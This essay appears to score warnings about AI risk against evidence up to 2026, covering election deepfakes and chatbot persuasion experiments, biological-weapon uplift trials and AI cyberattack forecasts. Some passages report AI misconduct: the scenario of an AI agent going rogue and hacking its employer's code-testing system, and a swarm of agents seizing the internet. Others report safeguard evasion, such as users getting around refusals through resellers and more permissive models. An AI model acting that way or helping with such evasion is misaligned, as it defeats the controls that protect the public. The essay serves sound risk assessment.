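At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether to worry about language models that predict public opinion and help organisations fine-tune ways to influence voters. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called this "one of my areas of greatest concern", according to *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*, published by Hawley's office. Rappler also quotes him describing the ability of models "to manipulate, to persuade, to provide, sort of, one-on-one interactive disinformation". He was concerned because "we're going to face an election next year and these models are getting better", according to Al Jazeera's *Five key takeaways from OpenAI’s CEO Sam Altman’s Senate hearing*.

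That dates the worry to 2024 but gives no odds. Altman was also describing a machine that argues with one voter at a time, which is more unusual than faked pictures. In October 2023 he made a bolder forecast on X that AI would become superhuman at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", which he thought might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (reproduced in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

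The companies' election posts in early 2024 were more cautious. In January OpenAI said it was preparing for misleading deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people), large influence operations and chatbots posing as candidates. It also barred people from building campaign tools with its models until it knew how effective they were at personalised persuasion. The next month Anthropic announced a similar ban on using its models for campaigning.

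On February 16, 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They warned that such content could endanger the integrity of elections, and promised to work on detecting and labelling it. The warning is conditional, because the signatories were promising to reduce the danger they described.

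Microsoft's threat analysts came closest to a proper forecast. In April 2024 they wrote that China would, at a minimum, create and spread AI-generated content around major elections in India, South Korea and the United States, but that this content was unlikely to affect the results. Later that month they added that fears about sophisticated deepfake videos had not come true so far, and that simpler AI-edited fakes and faked audio would probably work better.

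None of these companies predicted that AI would decide an election. Some of the most alarming statements came from others. In January 2024, for example, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said AI was amplifying it.

### Attempts, reach and results

People did try to sway elections with AI fakes. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a faked recording appeared in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss buying votes. It spread during the legal pause in campaigning, when he had little chance to answer it. His party lost to Robert Fico's, which had led most polls before the recording appeared. Some commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake, but nobody measured how many voters heard the recording and changed their minds.

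In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact reports that a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, and that the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A jury acquitted the consultant in 2025. Biden won the primary easily, and PolitiFact says the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

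Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after the little-known Călin Georgescu won it. The ruling mentioned artificial intelligence in a general phrase about the undisclosed use of digital technology, but the intelligence files that the government released beforehand mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts, paid influencers and undeclared campaign money. Operators could have done all of that with the tools of 2019, so the most serious election failure of the year is poor evidence for the warnings about AI.

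Two systematic attempts to count cases found few. In May 2024, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, CETaS, reported signs of AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections held or due since January 2023. It later counted 16 viral AI fakes in Britain's general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. It found no sign that AI had measurably changed a result, but warned that the data were limited.

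OpenAI's reports are about covert influence operations, in which people, often working for a government, hide who they are. Its first, in May 2024, described five such operations that used its models. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation's content spreads beyond its own accounts. As Tadepalli notes, none scored above 2, and many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. By October, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, and it reported that none had used its models to build a viral audience.

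The most quoted number comes from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation during election periods in the United States, India, Indonesia, Brazil, the European Union and six other places. He concluded that the feared risks "did not materialize in a significant way" and wrote that covert networks had made only "incremental" gains from generative AI.

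### What the counts miss

Meta's percentage is a share of fact-checkers' ratings, so it doesn't measure how many people saw each item. Fact-checkers can label something as AI-made only if they recognise it, which is easier with a bad fake than a good one. The figure is also biased downwards because Clegg counted AI content only on politics and social topics but divided it by misinformation on every subject. These problems don't make it likely that the true share was large, but "less than 1 percent" is not the share of voters whom a fake reached.

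Operators can also move to other platforms or models. Clegg wrote that several had shifted much of their work to platforms with fewer safeguards, and that faked videos about the American election, which US intelligence linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram instead of on Meta's apps. OpenAI can see only its own customers, so an operation that ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's reports.

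Misuse is even harder to detect in private messages. Fact-checkers cannot read WhatsApp chats, so in India, where campaigns rely heavily on them, Meta and its partners set up a tipline where users could send suspicious clips. Misuse in small races is also easy to miss. People noticed the New Hampshire call because it imitated the president's voice, but a call imitating a school board candidate, sent to 2,000 people, might never reach a journalist.

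These counts also don't measure whether people stop believing real footage. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, an article about a deepfake in the 2026 Texas Senate race between Ken Paxton and James Talarico, that experts worry voters will begin to doubt what is genuine. A politician can use that doubt to dismiss an embarrassing recording.

### Did the safeguards work, or was there little to stop?

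The companies can say that the harm stayed small because their warnings led to safeguards. Meta's best evidence is that it refused 590,000 requests to create images of Biden, Harris, Trump and their running mates in the month before the American election. This shows that the filter had an effect, but not how many of the people making the requests wanted to deceive anyone.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer a different explanation in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every case in Wired magazine's database of AI use in elections in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. A candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution.

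For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor. The estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found cheap fakes, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut clips, seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the American election. They argue that misinformation is limited by demand rather than supply, because people look for false stories that match what they already believe, and a crude fake is enough.

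Their cost estimates are their own judgement, and a price per item is a poor guide to the costs of someone who wants 10,000 items. The database includes only cases that somebody noticed, and a similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133. They add that their argument may fit best in close, polarised races where the parties are equally able to reach voters.

Both explanations fit a quiet 2024, but they differ on what should have happened where safeguards were missing. If safeguards were holding people back, AI deception should have spread through tools that lacked them, which were easy to find. The Social Science Research Council records that OpenAI suspended chatbots representing two presidential candidates, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and that Kennedy's came back with another company's model. From August 2024, X's Grok chatbot let users make pictures of the candidates with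 few restrictions. Neither the Kennedy chatbot nor Grok led to a damaging wave of deception.

The prevalence of cheap fakes also supports the demand explanation, because filters on AI models do nothing to stop a person with video-editing software. That explanation is therefore the stronger one for faked images and clips, although safeguards probably reduced the number of attempts. Kapoor and Narayanan deserve some credit for arguing in 2023, when Meta released its Llama model, that the hard part of an influence operation was getting the material to people, which generative AI does not make easier.

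### How persuasive the models became

This explanation does not cover Altman's original worry. Crude videos made for people who already agree with them may change few minds, but a chatbot that argues well might persuade a voter who doesn't already agree. Researchers began to measure this seriously after the 2024 elections and found large effects.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports the largest experiments, in which people rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation with a model. The conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single written message, and 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards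 her. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

The hardest test came from researchers at Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against skilled persuaders who had money to gain from succeeding, across 18,978 conversations. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

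The models moved people's agreement about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics. That was 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 more than the canvassers did. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity.

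Speed seems to explain most of the models' lead over human debaters. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made a model write at human speed and length, its lead over debaters they had coached fell to zero. The models won by making more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. That supports Altman's worry about interactive disinformation, at least regarding what models are able to do.

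But at a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Everyone in these experiments had also agreed to have a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, removed that advantage. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of covert arguing moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

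The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to debate it. Their experiment is the most realistic test so far and a good reason to discount the laboratory numbers. However, it covers only one economic policy, which most people rarely discuss with a chatbot but might discuss far more often in the last weeks of a campaign. A 1-point shift would also matter in a close race if a company or government could cause it among tens of millions of users. For now, the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that covert persuasion has a weak effect on each person it reaches.

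### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a faked news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The Munich signatories had feared this kind of last-minute deception, but Connolly won with 63 percent of the vote. Most voters evidently didn't believe the bulletin, never saw it, or saw a correction in time.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 are a better test because campaigns were by then using AI openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May, according to its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the number at 164 or more by September, with just under $80 million spent on them. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*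 (2026) reports that the project counted 220 in October, with more than $137 million spent on them, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Some of the increase probably comes from closer searching, and an ad that uses AI need not deceive anyone, but the project considers its totals an undercount because many states do not require a label.

If AI content had little effect in 2024 only because there was too little of it, the effect should have shown in 2026. Tadepalli argues that it didn't. Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI advertising, so a late swing from it should have helped them beat their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, also reports that the ads did not sway voters, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked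 candidates, won his Senate seat. The argument from the polls is suggestive at best, because polls miss for many reasons and Republicans might have lost by more without the ads.

The figures on text messages are more relevant because texting is close to the setting in which the models beat the debaters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that were using AI to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7 percent of targeted voters answered the chatbot. If each of them moved by the full 13 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the average shift among all targeted voters would be about 0.2 points, and most of that would fade within months.

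*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a model and $100 by traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. That saving is useful for a campaign, but far smaller than people imagine when they hear that a model can talk to millions.

Foreign operations have become better at reaching real audiences. Those in OpenAI's first report mostly failed to do so, but in October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false stories for small and medium-sized news outlets. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill says the copy was convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish. No one has shown that the stories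 changed any votes.

### A verdict for each claim

Most of the warnings cannot be scored if read literally, so the table lists the closest checkable version of each. The deadline is the end of 2024 for all of them except Altman's forecast about superhuman persuasion, which had no deadline and is scored as of December 2026.

| Claim | What the evidence reached | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People will use AI to deceive voters (OpenAI, the Munich signatories) | Attempted misuse in several countries | Borne out |
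| Deceptive AI content will reach voters on a large scale (implied by the accord) | A few widely heard fakes, and a small share of what fact-checkers rated | Not borne out on public platforms |
| Such content will change a result (the strongest reading of the accord) | No known case | Not borne out in national elections, cannot be scored in local ones |
| Chatbots will spread disinformation one to one (Altman) | No documented campaign that year | Not borne out |
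| China will create and spread AI content (Microsoft) | Attempted misuse | Borne out |
| AI will reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence (Altman) | Measured uplift, in text conversations | Partly borne out |

The first and fifth verdicts are weak evidence of foresight, because Chinese operators had already spread faked audio during Taiwan's election in January 2024 and Microsoft was forecasting more of something it had seen. Its analysts' judgement that the effect on results would probably be small was more useful, because many people then expected the opposite. The analysts could still have been wrong about a single close race without anyone finding out.

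Altman's prediction is only a partial success. The models beat the best people the researchers could recruit, but only in writing and only with volunteers, and nobody can say how long "well before" is until AI is superhuman in general. The experiments also suggest a "very strange" outcome that he did not mention, which is that machines can now out-argue champion debaters but fewer than one voter in fifty answers their texts.

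## The 2023 warning to Congress about biological attacks

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei warned a Senate subcommittee that AI could give many more people the ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack. Nothing like this had happened before, whereas people had already tried the kind of deception that the election warnings concerned. He put the danger two to three years away, so the period to check runs from July 2025 to July 2026.

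### Three versions of one claim

Amodei made the claim twice that day, and the two versions differ. In his written testimony, he saw a substantial risk that AI systems would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless suitable safeguards existed. He wrote that this "could greatly widen the range of actors" with the technical capability for a large-scale attack.

The official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that he left out the condition when he spoke and ended the sentence with "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He went on to say that Anthropic had put mitigations in its own models, but he no longer made the forecast depend on them. The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had already summarised the written statements in his opening remarks. He said several witnesses expected about "2 years before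 we see some of the biological, most severe dangers", and that it might be sooner. His summary left out the third year and the condition. It also predicted when the dangers would appear, whereas the original forecast was about what people would be able to do.

Reporters mostly worked from the spoken version. Fox News quoted it accurately, so its report also lacked the condition. The Washington Times (2023) paraphrased it as a substantial risk of AI filling in all the missing pieces in two to three years. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened with a looser warning of AI "even helping to produce weapons of mass destruction", which is easier to satisfy because a model can help without supplying every step.

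| Version | The danger | Timing | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | AI able to fill in all the missing pieces, which could widen the range of capable attackers | 2 to 3 years | Appropriate guardrails are missing |
| Spoken testimony | The same ability, enabling many more actors to carry out attacks | 2 to 3 years | None |
| The Washington Times | The same ability | 2 to 3 years | None |
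| Bloomberg's opening sentence | AI helping to produce weapons of mass destruction | "Much closer than anticipated" | None |
| Blumenthal's summary | The most severe biological dangers appear | 2 years | None |

Both versions of Amodei's warning are about ability and don't forecast an attack, though the spoken one comes closer to doing so. It is also unclear what he meant by the "missing pieces", which he tied to specialist knowledge that Google and textbooks lack. On a narrow reading, a model has to supply the knowledge for every difficult step. On a broad reading, an untrained person has to be able to carry out those steps with the model's help, which also takes practical skill. The evidence differs a good deal between the two readings.

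Amodei's forecast was about the systems he expected to exist in two to three years. So evidence counts if it concerns a model available by July 2026, even if the evidence came out later. Evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1 does not count because Anthropic released the model after that date.

### Test scores

Models outscored virologists on written questions before the window opened. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about solving practical problems in virology. The best model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, even within their own specialities. METR identifies that model as OpenAI's o3. During the window, on a version with images, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 0.57 and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, scored 0.56, while the experts averaged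 0.221.

Those scores show that a model can answer difficult questions one at a time, but the forecast was about all the missing pieces together. Having specialists work through a whole plan with the model is a better test of that. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports the results of such a test, in which more than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give).

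The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists complained that it gave elaborate solutions instead of simple ones that were more likely to work, and that its speculation sounded as confident as established fact. A user who knows the field can correct for both faults, but most of the people Amodei was worried about can't.

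### Uplift on a computer

Test scores don't show whether a model makes a person more capable, and there was little evidence on that when the window opened. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial on people. OpenAI had run one with GPT-4 in early 2024 and found no significant gain, so the comparison probably covered only current models. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift from Claude as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

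Zhang and colleagues then ran a larger study with 57 novices, 10 from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with a technical background. The novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, and some problems took up to 13 hours. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models at once. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

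This is the best evidence for the warning, but it has weaknesses. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices may have had longer. Participants knew which group they were in, and a few found some of the questions posted online in full. The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices did not get the most out of the models. All the tasks took place on a computer, so they did not test whether participants could produce a working organism.

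### Uplift in a laboratory

The only large test of that last step is a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial had 153 participants with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a properly equipped laboratory over eight weeks, from late June to late August 2025. Their only training was in safety and in how to use a language model. They attempted five tasks that together approximate making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they used was harmless.

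The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The group with AI did slightly worse, the opposite of what the warning implied, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

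The other results were more favorable to the models. On growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

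Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Given nine finishers in total, a split of four and five is about 2.4 times as probable if the models made no difference as it is if they doubled the odds, and about six times as probable as it is if they tripled them. By these Bayes factors, the trial is fair evidence against a very large gain in the laboratory and weak evidence against a moderate one.

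The participants' accounts help explain the result. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because watching someone's hands teaches a technique better than reading about it. The AI group became less confident that the models were helping between the second week and the eighth. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most precise biological detail, and beginners can't easily spot such errors. Hong and colleagues also found that people who used the models more did no better.

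The trial was easier than a real attempt because it supplied the equipment and materials, which a lone attacker would have to find, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined attacker would have more than eight weeks and could become much better at using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. One of the trial's senior researchers wrote for METR that the result had surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

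The models in both studies date from the spring and summer of 2025, so better software explains little of the difference between a fourfold gain and almost none. The difference suggests that by the start of the window, AI could supply much of the knowledge Amodei had in mind, and that a lack of knowledge was not the main thing stopping beginners. The trial provides no evidence about the later models in the window. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and according to METR, a team of four spent more than a year on it.

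### Anthropic's trials of its 2026 models

The evidence about those later models comes from the company that gave the warning, which had reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down. It does at least use outside graders in its trials and state in advance what result would count as notable.

In one trial of Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virus whose method is already published. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors that would each guarantee failure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. Ten people with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic had said it would regard an average below 1.8 as notable. No participant produced a complete protocol. In a second trial, ten biologists planned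 a biological catastrophe with the model's help. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by that help and likely to succeed.

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was the most capable model that Anthropic tested before Amodei's deadline. Anthropic wrote in its system card that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known biological or chemical weapon. It decided to treat the model as having that ability. The ability is close to what Amodei had forecast, and Anthropic made that decision about a month before the deadline.

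In the trials behind that decision, five teams each planned a catastrophe. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquiring and producing the agent. Reviewers tested the plans and found critical gaps in all of them.

A more striking result came from an exercise in protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with a language-model expert. Three were general microbiologists and three were plant-disease specialists, including two world-leading experts on the problem. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist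 knowledge. Six teams are far too few to settle anything, and every team included a trained biologist. But the result shows a model making up for missing expertise, at least on paper, which test scores alone cannot show.

### Recorded attempts and the absence of an attack

On September 15, 2026, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reported that Anthropic had acknowledged that users had asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. Such questions could come from students, novelists or testers, so they are poor evidence of an attempt to make one.

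Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detailed evidence, describing five biological cases. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published this kind of evidence before. Two cases involved research that could make dangerous viruses more harmful or better able to spread, one involved a grant application on another family of viruses, and two involved the computer-aided design of toxins, largely with stated medical aims. The people in all five cases were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they used resellers or disguised their location. Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

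The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it regards as adversaries. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with possible military uses. Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that such researchers routinely bypass its access controls, but says they are not evidence that a biological threat is imminent.

These cases don't establish a harmful purpose, which attempted misuse requires. They also don't fit Amodei's warning well. He was worried that AI would enable more people to mount an attack, but these researchers already had training, laboratories and, in some cases, government funding. Even if one of them was working on a weapon, AI would have been speeding up an existing programme, which is a different danger from the one he described to the senators.

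Anthropic's report has the same gap as OpenAI's reports on influence operations. It would not include an amateur who used another company's model or ran a model on a private computer.

There is no publicly known biological attack in which the attackers used AI, either inside the window or since. In September 2026, Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, still described the danger as a future one. He cited a Google DeepMind researcher who told the Financial Times that information AI uses to make a vaccine could also be used to "create a bioweapon". A secret state programme or an abandoned plot might never become public, but a large-scale attack would be hard to miss. The absence of one is still only weak evidence against Amodei, because a sceptic and someone who saw a serious but less-than-even risk would both have thought a year without an attack more likely than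 not.

### What the safeguards do to the score

The written version applies only if "appropriate guardrails" are missing, so a checker has to decide whether they were. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had already trained its models to be less likely to answer harmful biological requests and had built systems to detect abusive users. If measures like those were enough, the forecast would never have applied. He evidently thought they weren't, because he also asked for mandatory testing before release, which Congress had still not required when the forecast period ended.

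Developers strengthened their safeguards considerably. By 2026 Anthropic's classifiers were blocking the most dangerous biological requests to its leading models. In one of the five cases, this led a researcher to use the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Protection was much less consistent elsewhere. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from mid-2025 models. In another of Anthropic's cases, the operators of a reseller platform sent the requests that Claude refused to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the operators in May 2026, but they returned within days.

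Open-weight models provide the closest test of what the forecast predicted without adequate safeguards, because users can cheaply retrain them to remove their safeguards. Amodei warned in 2023 that bad actors might repurpose open-source models "if powerful enough open-source models become available". These models were less capable than the best closed ones throughout the forecast period. But if they lagged by less than a year, then by July 2026 anyone could download a model roughly as capable as those that had helped the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

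No known attack followed. That counts against the idea that safeguards on the leading models were the only thing preventing a catastrophe. It doesn't show what Mythos 5 would have done without safeguards, because only a few organisations had it in that form. Anthropic conceded that a determined and well-resourced state might obtain that version, for instance by stealing it.

The condition that guardrails are missing is much less of a problem for assessing the claim about ability. Active Site's trial ran with the classifiers off, and Anthropic's trials mostly used versions of its models trained without the usual refusals. Their results therefore bear directly on whether models without guardrails could fill in the gaps.

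### The case for and against the warning

Someone defending the warning would argue that Amodei forecast an ability and called it a substantial risk, so the absence of attacks is irrelevant. In 2023 he said that AI could fill in some of the difficult steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Three years later, models outscored specialists on questions in their own field, novices using them beat experts on most of the tests that allowed a comparison, and generalist biologists outperformed leading specialists. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model would significantly help someone with basic training to build a known weapon. The defender could add that the main evidence against the warning, Active Site's trial, tested the oldest models from the period on beginners who had only just learned to use them.

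A critic would point to the word "all" in Amodei's warning. Every plan that non-specialists produced with Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 had critical flaws, and in the only large laboratory trial, people with AI finished no more often than those without it. Models supplied a great deal of knowledge, but the critic would say that Amodei misidentified the obstacle, which was skill, materials and judgement as much as information. Anthropic's June 2026 determination about its own product was a precaution rather than a finding. Amodei told senators that this was a grave threat to national security within three years, and nothing on that scale happened. MIT Technology Review also reports that quite a few scientists think existing protections against AI-designed weapons are sufficient.

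The critic is right about Amodei's literal claim, because no published trial met the demanding standard of "all the missing pieces". But most of the change since 2023 was in the direction he forecast, and his timing for knowledge was close, as the defender says. How much credit he deserves depends on how much of what was missing was knowledge rather than skill. His wording leans towards knowledge but doesn't rule out skill.

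| Outcome level | State by July 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ability shown in tests | Models outscored virologists on questions, but non-specialists' plans all had critical gaps | Partly borne out |
| Measured uplift | About fourfold on computer tasks, no significant gain in completing laboratory work | Partly borne out |
| Attempted misuse | Suspicious research by trained scientists, purpose unknown | Cannot be scored |
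| Harm done | No known case | Not borne out, if the claim is that attacks would occur |
| Harm on the scale warned of | No known case | Not borne out, on the same reading |

The first two verdicts apply to the spoken version, which had no condition, and to the written version if its condition about safeguards is ignored. Read literally, the written version cannot be scored, because developers put some of the guardrails in place and nobody had agreed beforehand how many would be enough. The last two verdicts apply to Blumenthal's summary and to any recollection of the hearing as a prediction of attacks by 2026.

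This evidence doesn't settle whether Amodei's odds were good. Suppose "substantial risk" meant between 5 and 50 percent, and a sceptic had said 0.1 percent. If no model filled in all the missing pieces, the sceptic gave the actual outcome at most twice the probability Amodei did. If Mythos 5 could do what Anthropic was unable to rule out, Amodei gave the actual outcome between 50 and 500 times the probability the sceptic did. Deciding between them would take a laboratory trial of a 2026 model with its safeguards off, large enough to detect a moderate gain.

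## Warnings of AI-enabled cyberattacks and recorded malicious use

Criminals and governments were breaking into computers long before AI could help them. Anyone checking warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks will therefore find plenty of harm, but it is hard to tell how much of it AI caused or made worse.

### The warnings and their deadlines

In his 2023 Senate testimony, Dario Amodei extrapolated two to three years ahead and wrote that AI systems "could be misused on a grand scale" in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and especially biology. The research he described was on biology, and he was less sure about the other fields, writing only that "we suspect that similar misuse may be possible". The deadline for this forecast, as for the biological one, is July 2026 at the latest, and he gave no odds.

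On April 22, 2025, Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025) reported that the company expected AI-powered virtual employees "to begin roaming corporate networks in the next year". The story came from an interview with Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, but that wording is the reporter's, and none of Clinton's quoted remarks contains a date. A day later, Nolan (2025), in *AI employees with ‘memories’ and company passwords are a year away*, wrote more cautiously that they "could be just one year away". Clinton was describing agents with their own memories, company roles, accounts and passwords. He warned, without giving a date, that one of them might go rogue while completing a task and hack the system its employer uses to test new code.

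OpenAI issued its main warning of late 2025 on December 10, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November, and OpenAI was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of cyber capability. A model at that level can create working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws nobody yet knows about, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies and industrial sites. The headline of Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described this risk as likely, but OpenAI had stated only a planning assumption, with no probability or deadline.

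Anthropic made several claims that need separate verdicts when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It described the model as "a leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws, predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and warned that without safeguards they could make cyberattacks of all kinds "much more frequent and destructive". In a cybersecurity action plan that month, OpenAI also forecast that a few leading American laboratories were unlikely to remain the only ones with such abilities for long.

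Neither company set a deadline until June 2, when Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models "within 6 to 12 months" and that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. That window opened on December 2, 2026, and closes in June 2027. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents that might seize the internet has a later deadline.

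### Recorded misuse through 2025

The first reports of malicious use were reassuring. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that five state-linked hacking groups had used OpenAI's models, which OpenAI judged had given them only limited, incremental help. In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed hackers were working faster with its Gemini models, but that it had not seen them gain new abilities.

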